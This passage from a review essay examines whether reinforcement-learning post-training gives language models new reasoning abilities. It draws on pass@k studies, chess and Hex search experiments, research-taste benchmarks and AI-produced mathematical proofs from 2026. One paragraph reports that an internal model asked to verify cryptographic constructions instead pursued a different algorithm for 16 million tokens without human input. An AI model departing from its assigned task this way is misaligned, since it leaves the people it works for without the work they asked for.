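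Ordinary RLVR had failed on this family because it learns from the difference between successful and failed attempts, and here every attempt failed. Sun and colleagues therefore began by giving the model partial credit for each test case that its program passed, which raised the rate of complete solutions above zero but below 1%. Then they rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate barely changed for about 450 training steps, then rose sharply. The method failed on a harder family, where partial credit never led to a complete solution.

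The 12,800 failures put the base model's average success rate on these puzzles below about 0.023%, and no teacher had supplied any solutions. This is good evidence that RLVR can do more than refine solutions a model already produces occasionally, but it does not quite prove a qualitative gain. At a success rate of 0.023%, a model would have a 95% chance of solving a puzzle at least once in about 12,800 attempts, and a small model can make that many. The base model also did not get the partial credit that guided the training. An evaluator could have kept the program that passed the most tests, asked the model to improve it, and repeated the process.

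*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) tested its base model more thoroughly. The model failed 1,024 times on each of the 32 hardest of 80 test problems, which puts its average success rate on those problems below 0.01%. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. Training the model to imitate its own correct answers improved it faster than reinforcement learning at first, especially on easier problems, but the gains soon levelled off.

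Other claims that training lets a model solve new problems rest on far fewer attempts. In *KARL* (2026), a trained search agent's best result from two attempts beat its base model's best from sixteen. That is a large gain in efficiency, but the base model might still catch up with a hundred attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models saved partway through pretraining and raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics. A half-trained model probably has more left to learn from practice than a finished one, so the result may not apply to the models that developers normally train this way. *PRISM* (2026) reports rising success on programming problems that its starting model had always failed, but the strength of this evidence depends on how many times that model had tried them.

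The choice of training objective may matter too. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* changes the objective so that training does more to preserve rare successes. The resulting model solved every problem that its base model and a GRPO-trained version solved, plus three that neither solved.

### Training with a few worked examples

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to extend the range of problems that five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters could solve. In each of three rounds, a model first made 256 attempts at every training problem to find those at or just beyond its limit. A stronger model then wrote worked solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the weaker model learned from the solutions before training with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

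On three mathematics benchmarks, ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average, while the curriculum raised it by 9.8. Counting each model separately, the base models left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these, but the total unsolved fell only to 350, so they must also have failed 38 that they had solved before. If the training had changed nothing, chance would have moved about as many problems in one direction as in the other, so most of the 226 are probably real gains. The counts are rough, since for one model the paper's benchmark scores imply 53 unsolved problems at the start, but its problem-by-problem count gives 86.

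The cause of the gains is less clear. Learning from a stronger model's worked solutions is distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found to expand the range of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues compared the full curriculum with the base models and ordinary RLVR, but not with a curriculum that had no teacher. Some base scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five models, which DeepSeek had distilled for reasoning, solved no AIME 2024 problems with one attempt and only 17% with 256. A tight limit on answer length could explain this. If so, part of the improvement may have come from learning to finish within the limit.

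*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) measured how much such effects contribute by comparing 20 trained models with the models they started from, on mathematics and physics problems with fixed token budgets. It divided each gain into the parts due to finishing more often, answering more reliably and solving new problems. When the starting model had enough tokens, the gain came mainly from answering more reliably. Training rarely enabled a model to solve problems that its starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts. A model that solves a problem 31% of the time can plausibly fail eight times in a row, so this test should overcount new solutions, which makes the low count more convincing. However, the measure subtracts problems lost from problems gained, so it can miss new solutions that are offset by losses.

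### Twenty-nine problems that training fixed

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. They then let the base model try each problem 64 times.

| Attempts | Share of the 29 problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5% |
| 4 | 60% |
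| 8 | 78% |
| 16 | 91% |
| 32 | 97% |
| 64 | 100% |

The base model could already solve every problem that training "fixed". Most would have taken it only a few attempts, since a single random attempt succeeded almost a quarter of the time. They had counted as failures because the original test scored only the model's most likely answer.

Du and colleagues also found that much of the early improvement in a related model had little to do with mathematics. The grader accepted an answer only if it was inside a particular marker, which the base model usually left out. After brief training, the share of answers the grader accepted rose from 5% to 17.5%, while the share that were correct rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Much longer training did raise the share of correct answers, from 30% to 41%.

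Putting a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, raised a base model's score on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost level with the trained model's 76.0%. On the harder MATH500, examples closed only about a third of the gap between the two models. An evaluator should therefore give the base model a good prompt before concluding that it can't do something. Yue and colleagues deliberately left out such examples to keep the comparison fair, so their base models may have been more capable than their scores suggested.

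These results are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues. Standard RLVR can reinforce only what a model already gets right occasionally, so the problems it fixes tend to be ones the base model could solve with more attempts. Sun and colleagues chose puzzles the base model never solved and added partial credit as a training signal. The evidence, which comes from small open models, suggests that ordinary RLVR mostly makes existing solutions more likely, and that partial credit, worked examples or a different objective can help a model find new ones. The companies with the strongest models generally don't release the base models, so outsiders cannot run this test on them.

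### Sharper steps

Because the success rates of the individual steps multiply together, training can also make a model much better at long problems without teaching it any new step. If a problem takes eight steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, it solves the whole problem about 6% of the time. At 95% per step, it solves the problem about 66% of the time.

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation with invented systems of algebra. One is loosely based on the rotors of an Enigma machine. Its only operation combines two settings by adding their letters, counting A as 0 and wrapping from Z back to A, so ACZ combined with BBC gives BDB. The researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on problems with two to five operations in a row.

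After training only on single-operation problems, models solved 22.6% of the problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, succeeding in at least one of eight attempts. Their average success rate on these newly solved problems was about 60%. How often a model solved a long problem also correlated with the product of its success rates on the individual steps (correlations of 0.69 to 0.96).

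Whether a gain is qualitative depends on how many attempts the earlier model is allowed. In an illustration by Wang and colleagues, training raises a model's accuracy on each of five steps from 30% to 70%, and its success rate on the whole problem from 0.24% to 17%. They call the result a new capability, treating the starting model as incapable because it would typically fail 128 times in a row. But that model would solve the problem within 128 attempts 27% of the time, and about 1,230 attempts would give it a 95% chance. If a computer can check the answers, the gain is therefore quantitative.

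Repeating whole solutions is also an inefficient way to use an unreliable model. An evaluator can instead divide the eight-step problem into its steps, have the 70% model attempt each step 25 times, and keep the majority answer. If the model's errors are independent, it then gets each step right at least 98% of the time and the whole problem right about 87% of the time, using 200 short attempts in total. When an older model fails a long problem, an evaluator can test it on each step separately. If it does well on every step, it may have failed the whole problem only because its errors accumulated.

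The same account helps explain why training can reduce pass@k at large *k*. RLVR maximises the average reward, which can push a model's success rate towards 100% on some problems and towards 0% on others. In the algebra experiments, the Llama and Gemma models became worse at some operations they had already mastered, while Qwen lost little.

### Old steps in a new order

One could argue that a solution made entirely of familiar steps is never a new kind of reasoning, because anyone who understands the steps can follow it and the older model could have written each of them. *What Outcome RL Buys* supports this view for ordinary RLVR. It examined physics problems that only the trained models had solved and sampled steps that seemed new. Of the sampled steps that a human confirmed, nine out of ten also appeared somewhere in the base models' attempts.

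This argument would rule out almost all novelty, because every computer program is a sequence of a few kinds of instruction and every formal proof applies a short list of rules. Bostrom's poodles could perform each operation of a genius's program, but they could not have chosen the program. Suppose that two models can both perform the ten operations possible at each of eight steps, and that only one sequence works. A model that chooses at random will find it about once in 100 million attempts, and one that chooses correctly 70% of the time at each step will find it about once in 17.

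In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the problem determined which operations to perform and in what order, so training could improve only how accurately the models carried out each operation. The experiments therefore show that more accurate execution can produce a large jump on its own, but not that it explains every large jump.

Sun and colleagues came closer to testing the ability to combine skills. They trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, using separate problems for features such as a moving container or gravity. Before training, the model solved almost no problems that combined these features in ways it had not practised. Afterwards it solved 60–70% of them, but it still failed nearly every problem designed to need a different strategy. The combinations were fairly easy to find, since the model could join the code for one feature to the code for another.

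A new combination of old steps should count as a qualitative gain if the older model could not have found it within a feasible budget, even with a good prompt and the same feedback. People may still be able to follow it. For example, a patient reader could check every line of a proof that uses only textbook steps, even if nobody would have thought to put them in that order.

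## Measuring judgment with search or execution held fixed

The algebra problems used by Wang and colleagues tested execution and gave the models no choices to make. The opposite design gives each contestant a fixed amount of search or execution and lets them choose how to use it. If two players examine the same number of positions, or two researchers have the same computer, assistant and hours, the winner must have made better choices or been lucky.

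### Chess with and without search

A chess engine chooses a move by trying out possible moves, the opponent's replies, the answers to those replies and so on. It can follow very few of these lines to the end of the game, so it stops partway through the rest and estimates who is winning. Its strength depends on how many positions it examines and how well it judges each one. Early programs combined large searches with hand-written rules for judging positions, an approach that led to IBM's Deep Blue. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero and its open-source counterpart, Leela Chess Zero, learned to judge positions by playing against themselves, but they still search during a game.

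Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a program could play chess on judgment alone. They had the engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in every position from 10 million human games, spending 50 milliseconds per move. They then trained a neural network with 270 million parameters to predict these 15 billion estimates. To play, the network rates every legal move, usually about 30 of them, and picks the best without examining the opponent's replies.

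The network reached a blitz rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games that the network might have failed to finish, that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two sets of ratings may not be comparable. The network also had a little help from search. When both it and Stockfish rated all of its top five moves as almost certain to win, Stockfish chose among them, because the network could otherwise switch between winning plans without completing any.

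Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament between programs, with and without search. The ratings are Elo scores. A player rated *d* points higher than its opponent should score an average of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ per game, which is 64% for a lead of 100 points and 91% for a lead of 400.

| Program | Search | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's value network | None | 1992 |
| DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network | None | 2299 |
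| Leela's value network | None | 2418 |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations per move | 2470 |
| Stockfish 16 (the network's teacher) | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 |
| Leela | 400 simulations per move | 2858 |

With search fixed at 400 simulations, Leela is rated 388 points above AlphaZero and should score about 90% against it. Most of that advantage must come from Leela's better network. Judgment can also substitute for search. Leela's network without search is rated only 52 points below AlphaZero with search, so the two are fairly evenly matched.

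However, evaluating the same number of positions doesn't mean doing the same amount of computation, because a larger network does more arithmetic on each position. Some of that arithmetic may itself be a kind of search. Ruoss and colleagues point out that a transformer could learn to work through a series of steps, layer by layer. When they varied the number of layers but not the number of parameters, a 2-layer network solved 55% of a set of chess puzzles and a 16-layer network solved 81%, with no further gain at 32 layers. "Without search" therefore means only that no search happens outside the network.

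The network did not match its teacher, and Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether a larger one would. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela team, reports that its transformers outperform the Ruoss networks at a similar size with less computation. One of these transformers found the only drawing move in a position with a fortress, a defensive set-up that the attacker cannot break through. Searching a few more moves ahead would help little there, because the attacker still has more pieces at the end of every line. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a newer Leela network, BT4, as grandmaster level when it chooses each move in a single pass. In that paper's test against a person, BT4 won all five games, but the opponent's rating was only a little over 2100.

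The strongest chess programs still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on a different scale from the tournament's ratings.

### The exchange rate between training and search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search a better-trained network can replace in the game of Hex. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and had the snapshots play one another. Another program, MoHex, plays perfectly on these board sizes, so Jones could also measure how far each snapshot was from perfect play.

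On the 9×9 board, a network with ten times the training compute needed only about a fifteenth of the search compute to play equally well. For a network of fixed size, if $C_1$ of training and a search of $n_1$ positions produce a certain strength, then with training $C_2$ the same strength takes about

$$n_2=n_1\left(\frac{C_1}{C_2}\right)^{1.18}$$

positions, where 1.18 is the base-10 logarithm of 15. At this rate, about 200 times as much training would replace a search of 512 positions, the largest Jones tried, with a glance at one.

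Training and search can substitute for each other only within limits. Once a player examines just one position, better training can't reduce its search any further and can only make it stronger. Adding search also eventually stops helping. Each snapshot's rating followed an S-shaped curve that flattened out as its search grew from 1 position to 512, so a poorly trained network may level off before it catches up with a well-trained one.

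In principle, a player with no judgment could still win by examining every possible position. A 9×9 board has 81 cells, each empty, black or white, so there are up to about 4 × 10³⁸ arrangements. A computer that checked a billion per second would need about 10²² years. Judgment and search are therefore fully interchangeable in theory, but only over a limited range with any feasible amount of computation. An improvement in judgment is a quantitative gain if a feasible amount of extra search could match it, and a qualitative gain otherwise.

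Playing strength in Hex rose smoothly with training compute. Jones had wondered whether it would jump at some level of compute, which might have meant that the network had found a key insight. The smooth curve doesn't rule out new insights, since hundreds of small ones would produce a smooth curve too. A player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the time. The same would happen if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number won. With 200 draws against 100, the first player would have the highest number two times out of three. Perhaps better-trained Hex players have a larger pool of strategies to pick from, but Jones treated the similarity as a coincidence pending evidence from other games. The similarity is also only approximate. For ten times the compute, the random-number model predicts a lead of 400 Elo points, while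 Jones measured about 500.

### Choosing experiments for someone else to run

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) applied the same design to AI research. It has eight open-ended tasks, on topics such as selecting training data, fine-tuning models and predicting human preferences. The tasks are secret, but one discarded example was to choose 500 million tokens from a 5-billion-token pool of raw web text in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them would predict clean text as well as possible.

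The contestant acts as the Researcher, who proposes experiments and interprets the results but may not write or run any experiment code. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, does the coding for every contestant without knowing whether the instructions come from a person or a machine. It is told to reject vague proposals rather than fill in the gaps, and other models check that it gives no advice. Each run can use one H100 GPU for up to 40 hours and can last up to 120 hours overall.

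The human participants were 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The models were scored on their average over six runs per task, so the comparison somewhat favours the humans.

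To compare two runs, Jaffe and Sherburn take the weaker run's final score and find when the stronger run first reached it. If an expert finishes a 40-hour run with a certain score and a model reaches that score after 20 hours, the model's *compute multiplier* is 40/20 = 2. The weaker run always counts as using its whole budget, so the multiplier would still be 2, not 1.5, if the expert had reached the final score after 30 hours and then made no progress.

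They then take the geometric mean over runs and tasks, so a model that is four times as efficient on one task and a quarter as efficient on another averages 1. A direct comparison is not very informative for models far above or below the experts, so they measure each model against a reference of similar age (GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5.0) and convert the result into expert units. The table also gives each model's final score on a scale where 0 is a naive solution and 1 is the best expert's.

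| Contestant | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | – | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

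Opus 5.5 needed the equivalent of about 17 hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40, at an average cost of $282 per run compared with $9,123. Its final score was only 14% better. Progress on these tasks slows as a run goes on, so a slightly better score can correspond to a large saving in compute. This probably also helps explain why the leading models' multiplier has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months.

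Separating research from coding doesn't seem to have distorted the results. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs, its multiplier was 0.80, almost the same as the 0.84 it achieved when the work was divided.

### What the multiplier says about kinds of reasoning

The multiplier measures how quickly the stronger contestant reaches the weaker one's result. Whether a gain is quantitative depends instead on how long the weaker contestant would take to reach the stronger one's result. A multiplier of 0.07 for o1 means the expert could match o1's final score with 7% of the compute. It doesn't follow that o1 could match the expert with 14 times the compute. That is doubtful, because older models such as o1 often did little after their first valid solution except adjust that solution's settings.

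Jaffe and Sherburn ran one experiment that comes closer to testing this. TasteVal fixes the computer time for experiments but does not limit how much the Researcher can think. They gave Opus 5.0 a version of the software that made it write 200,000 tokens between experiments, unless the current experiment finished first. On six of the tasks, this made it 1.38 times as efficient as it was with the standard software (95% interval 0.86 to 2.18), and its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of Opus 5.5. It cost 42% more to run than Opus 5.5. The intervals are too wide to show that the two are equal, but the gain from Opus 5.0 to 5.5 looks quantitative, since the older model could apparently achieve most of it by thinking for longer.

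The transcripts suggest that the extra thinking helped Opus 5.0 work more like a careful human researcher. It wrote down numerical predictions before running experiments, decided in advance when to abandon an experiment, and read more of the literature.

The models that beat the experts did so mostly by combining known methods well. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 final submissions from 18 models. "Tuned" submissions followed a known recipe, "composed" ones combined known components, "modified" ones changed the structure of a component, and "invented" ones contained a component that did not exist in the literature. None of the submissions was classified as invented, and neither were any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs.

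This is weaker evidence against new kinds of reasoning than it sounds, because the experts didn't invent anything either. Their submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Perhaps 40 hours on one chip is too little for an invention to improve the results. The labels also don't show how hard a combination was to find.

In some ways the experts had better judgment. The best experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. The models may also have depended on a clear score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and no expert attempted the harder version.

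### Judging proposals without running them

A benchmark can remove execution by having models judge only which idea is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), an Anthropic benchmark unrelated to TasteVal, had models choose the better proposal from pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5.

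The researchers' first scores were nearly useless as a standard, because their preferences matched each other's only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues therefore had them discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Some disagreements disappeared when one person realised they had misread a proposal, but others came from different expectations about which techniques would work. Agreement rose to 68% among revised preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals scored at least two points apart and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which the estimated agreement between researchers was 77%.

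Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers on 48% of pairs at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. When it had to score one proposal at a time, which is harder, its agreement rose from 46% to 58%. At least for this model, judgment can improve with test-time compute, as search does, so an evaluator comparing two models' judgment has to match their thinking budgets as well as their experiments.

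The evidence for this is weak, though. Twelve points is 11 of the 92 pairs, and each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Fable 5 was the only one of five models to improve in both formats, and picking the best of five makes a lucky result more likely. Opus 5 stayed close to chance even though it matched the experts on TasteVal, so the two benchmarks seem to measure quite different abilities.

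Some of Fable 5's mistakes were systematic. It agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have agreed with them on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same prompt, when guessing would have matched about 9. On same-prompt pairs, models tended to favour the proposal that answered the prompt more directly, although both they and the researchers had been told not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the prompt, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points. More compute may make a model's judgments more consistent without correcting a bias like this one, as in the self-evaluation experiments by Buvanesh and colleagues.

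TASTE also can't detect judgment that is better than the researchers' own. If a model correctly foresaw that a popular proposal would fail, it would lose a point. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) used later publications as the standard instead of raters. They had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature as it stood in 2025, then compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the field but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This standard also misses some good judgment, since a model gets no credit for a good idea that nobody pursued. TasteVal avoids the problem by scoring what the experiments produced, which is practical because scoring a solution usually takes less than ten minutes. But for a proposal about the risks of future AI systems, the result might not arrive for years.

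## Looking for unfamiliar methods in problems and proofs

Most of the experiments so far count the problems a model solves without examining how it solves them. An evaluator can look for a new method directly by building problems that familiar methods can't solve, or by asking experts to study what a model has produced. Building such problems allows a controlled experiment, but the evaluator has to know the unfamiliar method in advance. Experts can notice a method nobody knew, but they usually see only the finished solution and have nothing to compare it with.

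### Problems that defeat a familiar method

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a mathematics benchmark built from 40 problem templates in arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic. A program fills in the details of each problem and computes the answer. Each template calls for one strategy, so the researchers know which strategies a model has practised. They adapted the benchmark's three kinds of test from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's classification of creativity.

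| Kind | Practice problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon | Do the same for a regular 12-sided polygon |
| Compositional | Find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers; separately, find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| Transformative | Count the five-letter words that three c's, two a's and two t's can make | Count the *n*-letter words that *n* − 1 copies each of three letters can make |

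In the exploratory tests, a model practises on the two lowest levels of complexity and then faces higher ones. In the compositional tests, it practises two skills only separately and then faces problems that need both. In the transformative tests, the new problems look like the practice problems, but the practised tactic either fails or becomes very laborious.

The word-counting problem is of the laborious kind. A model can count the practice words case by case, according to how often each letter appears, but for the ten-letter words in the test this means adding up 63 cases. A much quicker method is to take all 3ⁿ words that three letters can make and subtract the three that need more copies of a letter than are available. This gives 3ⁿ − 3, or 59,046 for ten letters. A model that gets this right may have found the shortcut or added up all 63 cases.

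Another transformative problem rules out the practised tactic completely. The model practises on cubic equations whose solutions are fractions, which it can find by trying a short list of candidates. It then has to solve

$$x^5+10x^3+20x-4=0,$$

which has no such solution. Substituting *x* = *t* − 2/*t* leaves *t*⁵ − 32/*t*⁵ = 4, a quadratic equation in *t*⁵, and the exact answer is $2^{3/5}-2^{2/5}$, or about 0.196. An evaluator looking for new methods should prefer problems like this one, because no amount of extra patience with the old tactic will solve them.

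### What practice improved

Sun, Hu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, using the GRPO algorithm and 1,000 practice problems at a time. Both models showed the same pattern.

Practice helped most on the exploratory problems, though unevenly. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 points at the practised levels and by 53 points at harder ones. In geometry, it rose by 31 points at the practised levels and 8 at harder ones. Accuracy barely improved on finding the greatest common divisor of very large numbers, and at the highest level it stayed at 3% even when the model had practised on every level below it.

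On the compositional problems, the models learned the separate skills but seldom combined them. For example, accuracy at counting shapes in rotated polygons rose by almost 70 points from a base of 13%. Accuracy on problems that combined skills typically rose by about 6 points or less, and the largest gain was 15 points.

Accuracy on the transformative problems stayed low and was often zero. One set improved by 10 points, but the model's written solutions showed that it was still using the old tactic, which worked on the easier variants. On transformative problems about the rank of a matrix, training lowered accuracy by 30 points from the base model's 70%, while raising accuracy on the practised kind by 56 points.

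This is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than it may appear. GRPO strengthens whatever succeeds, and the practice problems rewarded the familiar tactic, so nothing in the training encouraged the models to look for another. The scores also don't show whether a model would have found the trick in a few thousand attempts. In the bouncing-ball experiment by Sun, Cao and colleagues, described earlier, training helped a model combine skills but hardly helped it solve problems that needed a different strategy.

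Sun, Hu and colleagues also tested four of the strongest models of early 2025 (DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini), but only on problems of increasing complexity, where accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On one counting problem, all 32 attempts failed at the highest level, although a standard method would have needed to track only 36 intermediate results. A success rate of up to 9% is still plausible after 32 failures on a single problem.

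DeepSeek-R1's failures on matrix rank show why evaluators should read the reasoning as well as the answers. As the matrices grew, the share of the model's reasoning that consisted of calculation fell from about 65% to less than 40%, and guesses took its place. When the model did calculate, it was more accurate on the large matrices than on the small ones. It mainly needed to keep using the method it already had, but an evaluator who saw only the wrong answers might have concluded that it needed a new one.

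### New constructions in the proofs of autumn 2026

Open problems in mathematics are a natural version of the transformative test. Experts have usually tried the familiar methods, and no training data contains a full solution. In autumn 2026, AI models solved many such problems, including some that the models of early 2025 would have been very unlikely to solve.

One was the Unique Games Conjecture, proposed by the computer scientist Subhash Khot in 2002. It concerns large systems of equations of the form

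$$x_i-x_j=b_{ij}\pmod p,$$

in which the two sides have to leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. Suppose that some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations. According to the conjecture, if *p* is large enough, finding values that satisfy even 1% of them is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. It follows that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating a standard method of approximation is NP-hard too.

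Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 372 results on October 6, including a proof of a conjecture that Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on since about 2009. The proof checker Lean had verified a version of the proof, which was also released. Proofs in this area encode a proposed solution with so much redundancy that a test can detect errors by reading only a few symbols, and the choice of code is crucial. In text messages that evening, Moshkovitz wrote that the proof used a "completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction. She called it "some alien craziness", different from two codes familiar to specialists, though she thought a more natural proof might also exist.

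Moshkovitz then spent several weeks studying the proof with Khot and other experts, and with the help of GPT-6 Astra. In a lecture abstract on Aaronson's blog page *My Christmas gift*, dated October 30, she described the innovation as "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is a standard tool that earlier attempts to prove the conjecture had used. A few days later, in a three-hour lecture, she explained where those attempts got stuck and how the new code, which is based on a tree, gets around the obstacle. She didn't have time to cover the soundness analysis, the part of the proof that shows bad solutions fail the test.

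Her second description is the better guide to the ideas. She gave the first within hours of the paper's release and found the paper impossible to read without AI help, so some of the strangeness probably came from the writing. The code is still new, but within a month a specialist could relate it to codes she knew and say what problem it solved.

### An old identity and an unexpected use

The ideas behind the next result are easier to trace. In the 3SUM problem, the task is to decide whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero. The textbook algorithm takes about *n*² steps. Finding the shortest path between every pair of points in a network of *n* points takes about *n*³. Over several decades, researchers had found only slight speedups that left these exponents unchanged, and many results in complexity theory relied on the assumption that they could not be lowered. *Truly Subquadratic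 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the assumption for both problems by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent would save about 1% of the steps, ignoring the algorithm's enormous constant factors.

Claude found the central algorithm. Earlier researchers had shown that both problems reduce to multiplying two long, thin matrices when only a small share of the product's entries matter. An algorithm Don Coppersmith published in 1982 computes the whole product by splitting it repeatedly into smaller multiplications, which form a tree. It relies on an identity Arnold Schönhage had published the year before. Claude's algorithm visits only the branches needed to compute the wanted entries. This saves work because, with Schönhage's identity, many of those entries share the same branches.

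Alman and Vassilevska Williams call this a "simple algebraic technique". They had tried similar approaches with other identities, including a later and better-known set, without success. So people had already thought of the general strategy but had missed the older identity and the reason it would work. The discovery therefore looks like one that experts could have made with more time, although the search seems shorter now that everyone knows which identity to try.

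According to the paper, an Anthropic employee had asked an internal model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. The model instead developed the algorithm, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and extended it, replacing one of Claude's steps with known reductions and adding a version that answers queries one at a time.

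The last of the three results concerns the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a deterministic algorithm that finds one in linear time, so doubling the size of the network only doubles the work. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the best earlier deterministic method was extremely close to linear, and that a method using random choices had already reached linear time. Finding a deterministic linear-time algorithm had been a major open problem for decades, and Moshkovitz had spent about two years on it.

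Khanna and his co-authors wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely the model 6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the work. This establishes where the ideas came from but not whether they were unlike earlier ones, and Aaronson doesn't give an opinion on that in his post. Khanna's team of three was able to simplify the argument, which suggests that they understood it well.

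### From new mathematics to new reasoning

A construction can be new to mathematics without coming from a new kind of reasoning. The Long Code, one of the codes that earlier attempts at the Unique Games Conjecture relied on, was new in the 1990s, and nobody took it as a sign that its inventors could think in ways other mathematicians couldn't.

People had also made considerable progress on the conjecture. *Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) describes how Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra got about halfway by proving the same kind of hardness for systems in which almost half of the equations can be satisfied, instead of nearly all. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish another milestone in September 2026, as rumours of OpenAI's proof spread. Human researchers were still making progress when the AI overtook them,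 as one would expect if it was doing similar work faster.

Aaronson gives a similar judgment about a conjecture of his own. In 2009, he and Andris Ambainis conjectured that a certain kind of polynomial always has at least one influential variable, which would limit how much quantum computers can speed up some calculations. In November 2026, a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof obtained with an internal Claude model. Within days, Aaronson reported that human experts had understood the proof and written an exposition of it. He thought people would very likely have proved the conjecture themselves with some more years of work. If he is right, the gain over human experts is quantitative. But he had not yet understood the proof himself, so he was judging the problem and the people working on it more than the AI's ideas.

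Combining known techniques can also produce surprising results. In 1946, Paul Erdős conjectured that among *n* points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than *n*. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that an OpenAI model disproved this in May using algebraic number theory, a field that seems to have little to do with distances between points. Its construction beat Erdős's bound by raising the exponent of *n* about 10⁻³⁸ above 1. Will Sawin soon improved the exponent to about 1.014. vzocca argues in *A Discovery by Accident?* that every technique in the disproof was older than the result.

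A model that has read widely in both fields has an advantage over specialists who know only one. That advantage may come from knowledge rather than better reasoning, and a team with a specialist from each field could have had it too. But many teams would have that knowledge, and the difficult part may be seeing that the two fields fit together. If so, the combination could still be a qualitative gain, as with the eight-step problems discussed earlier.

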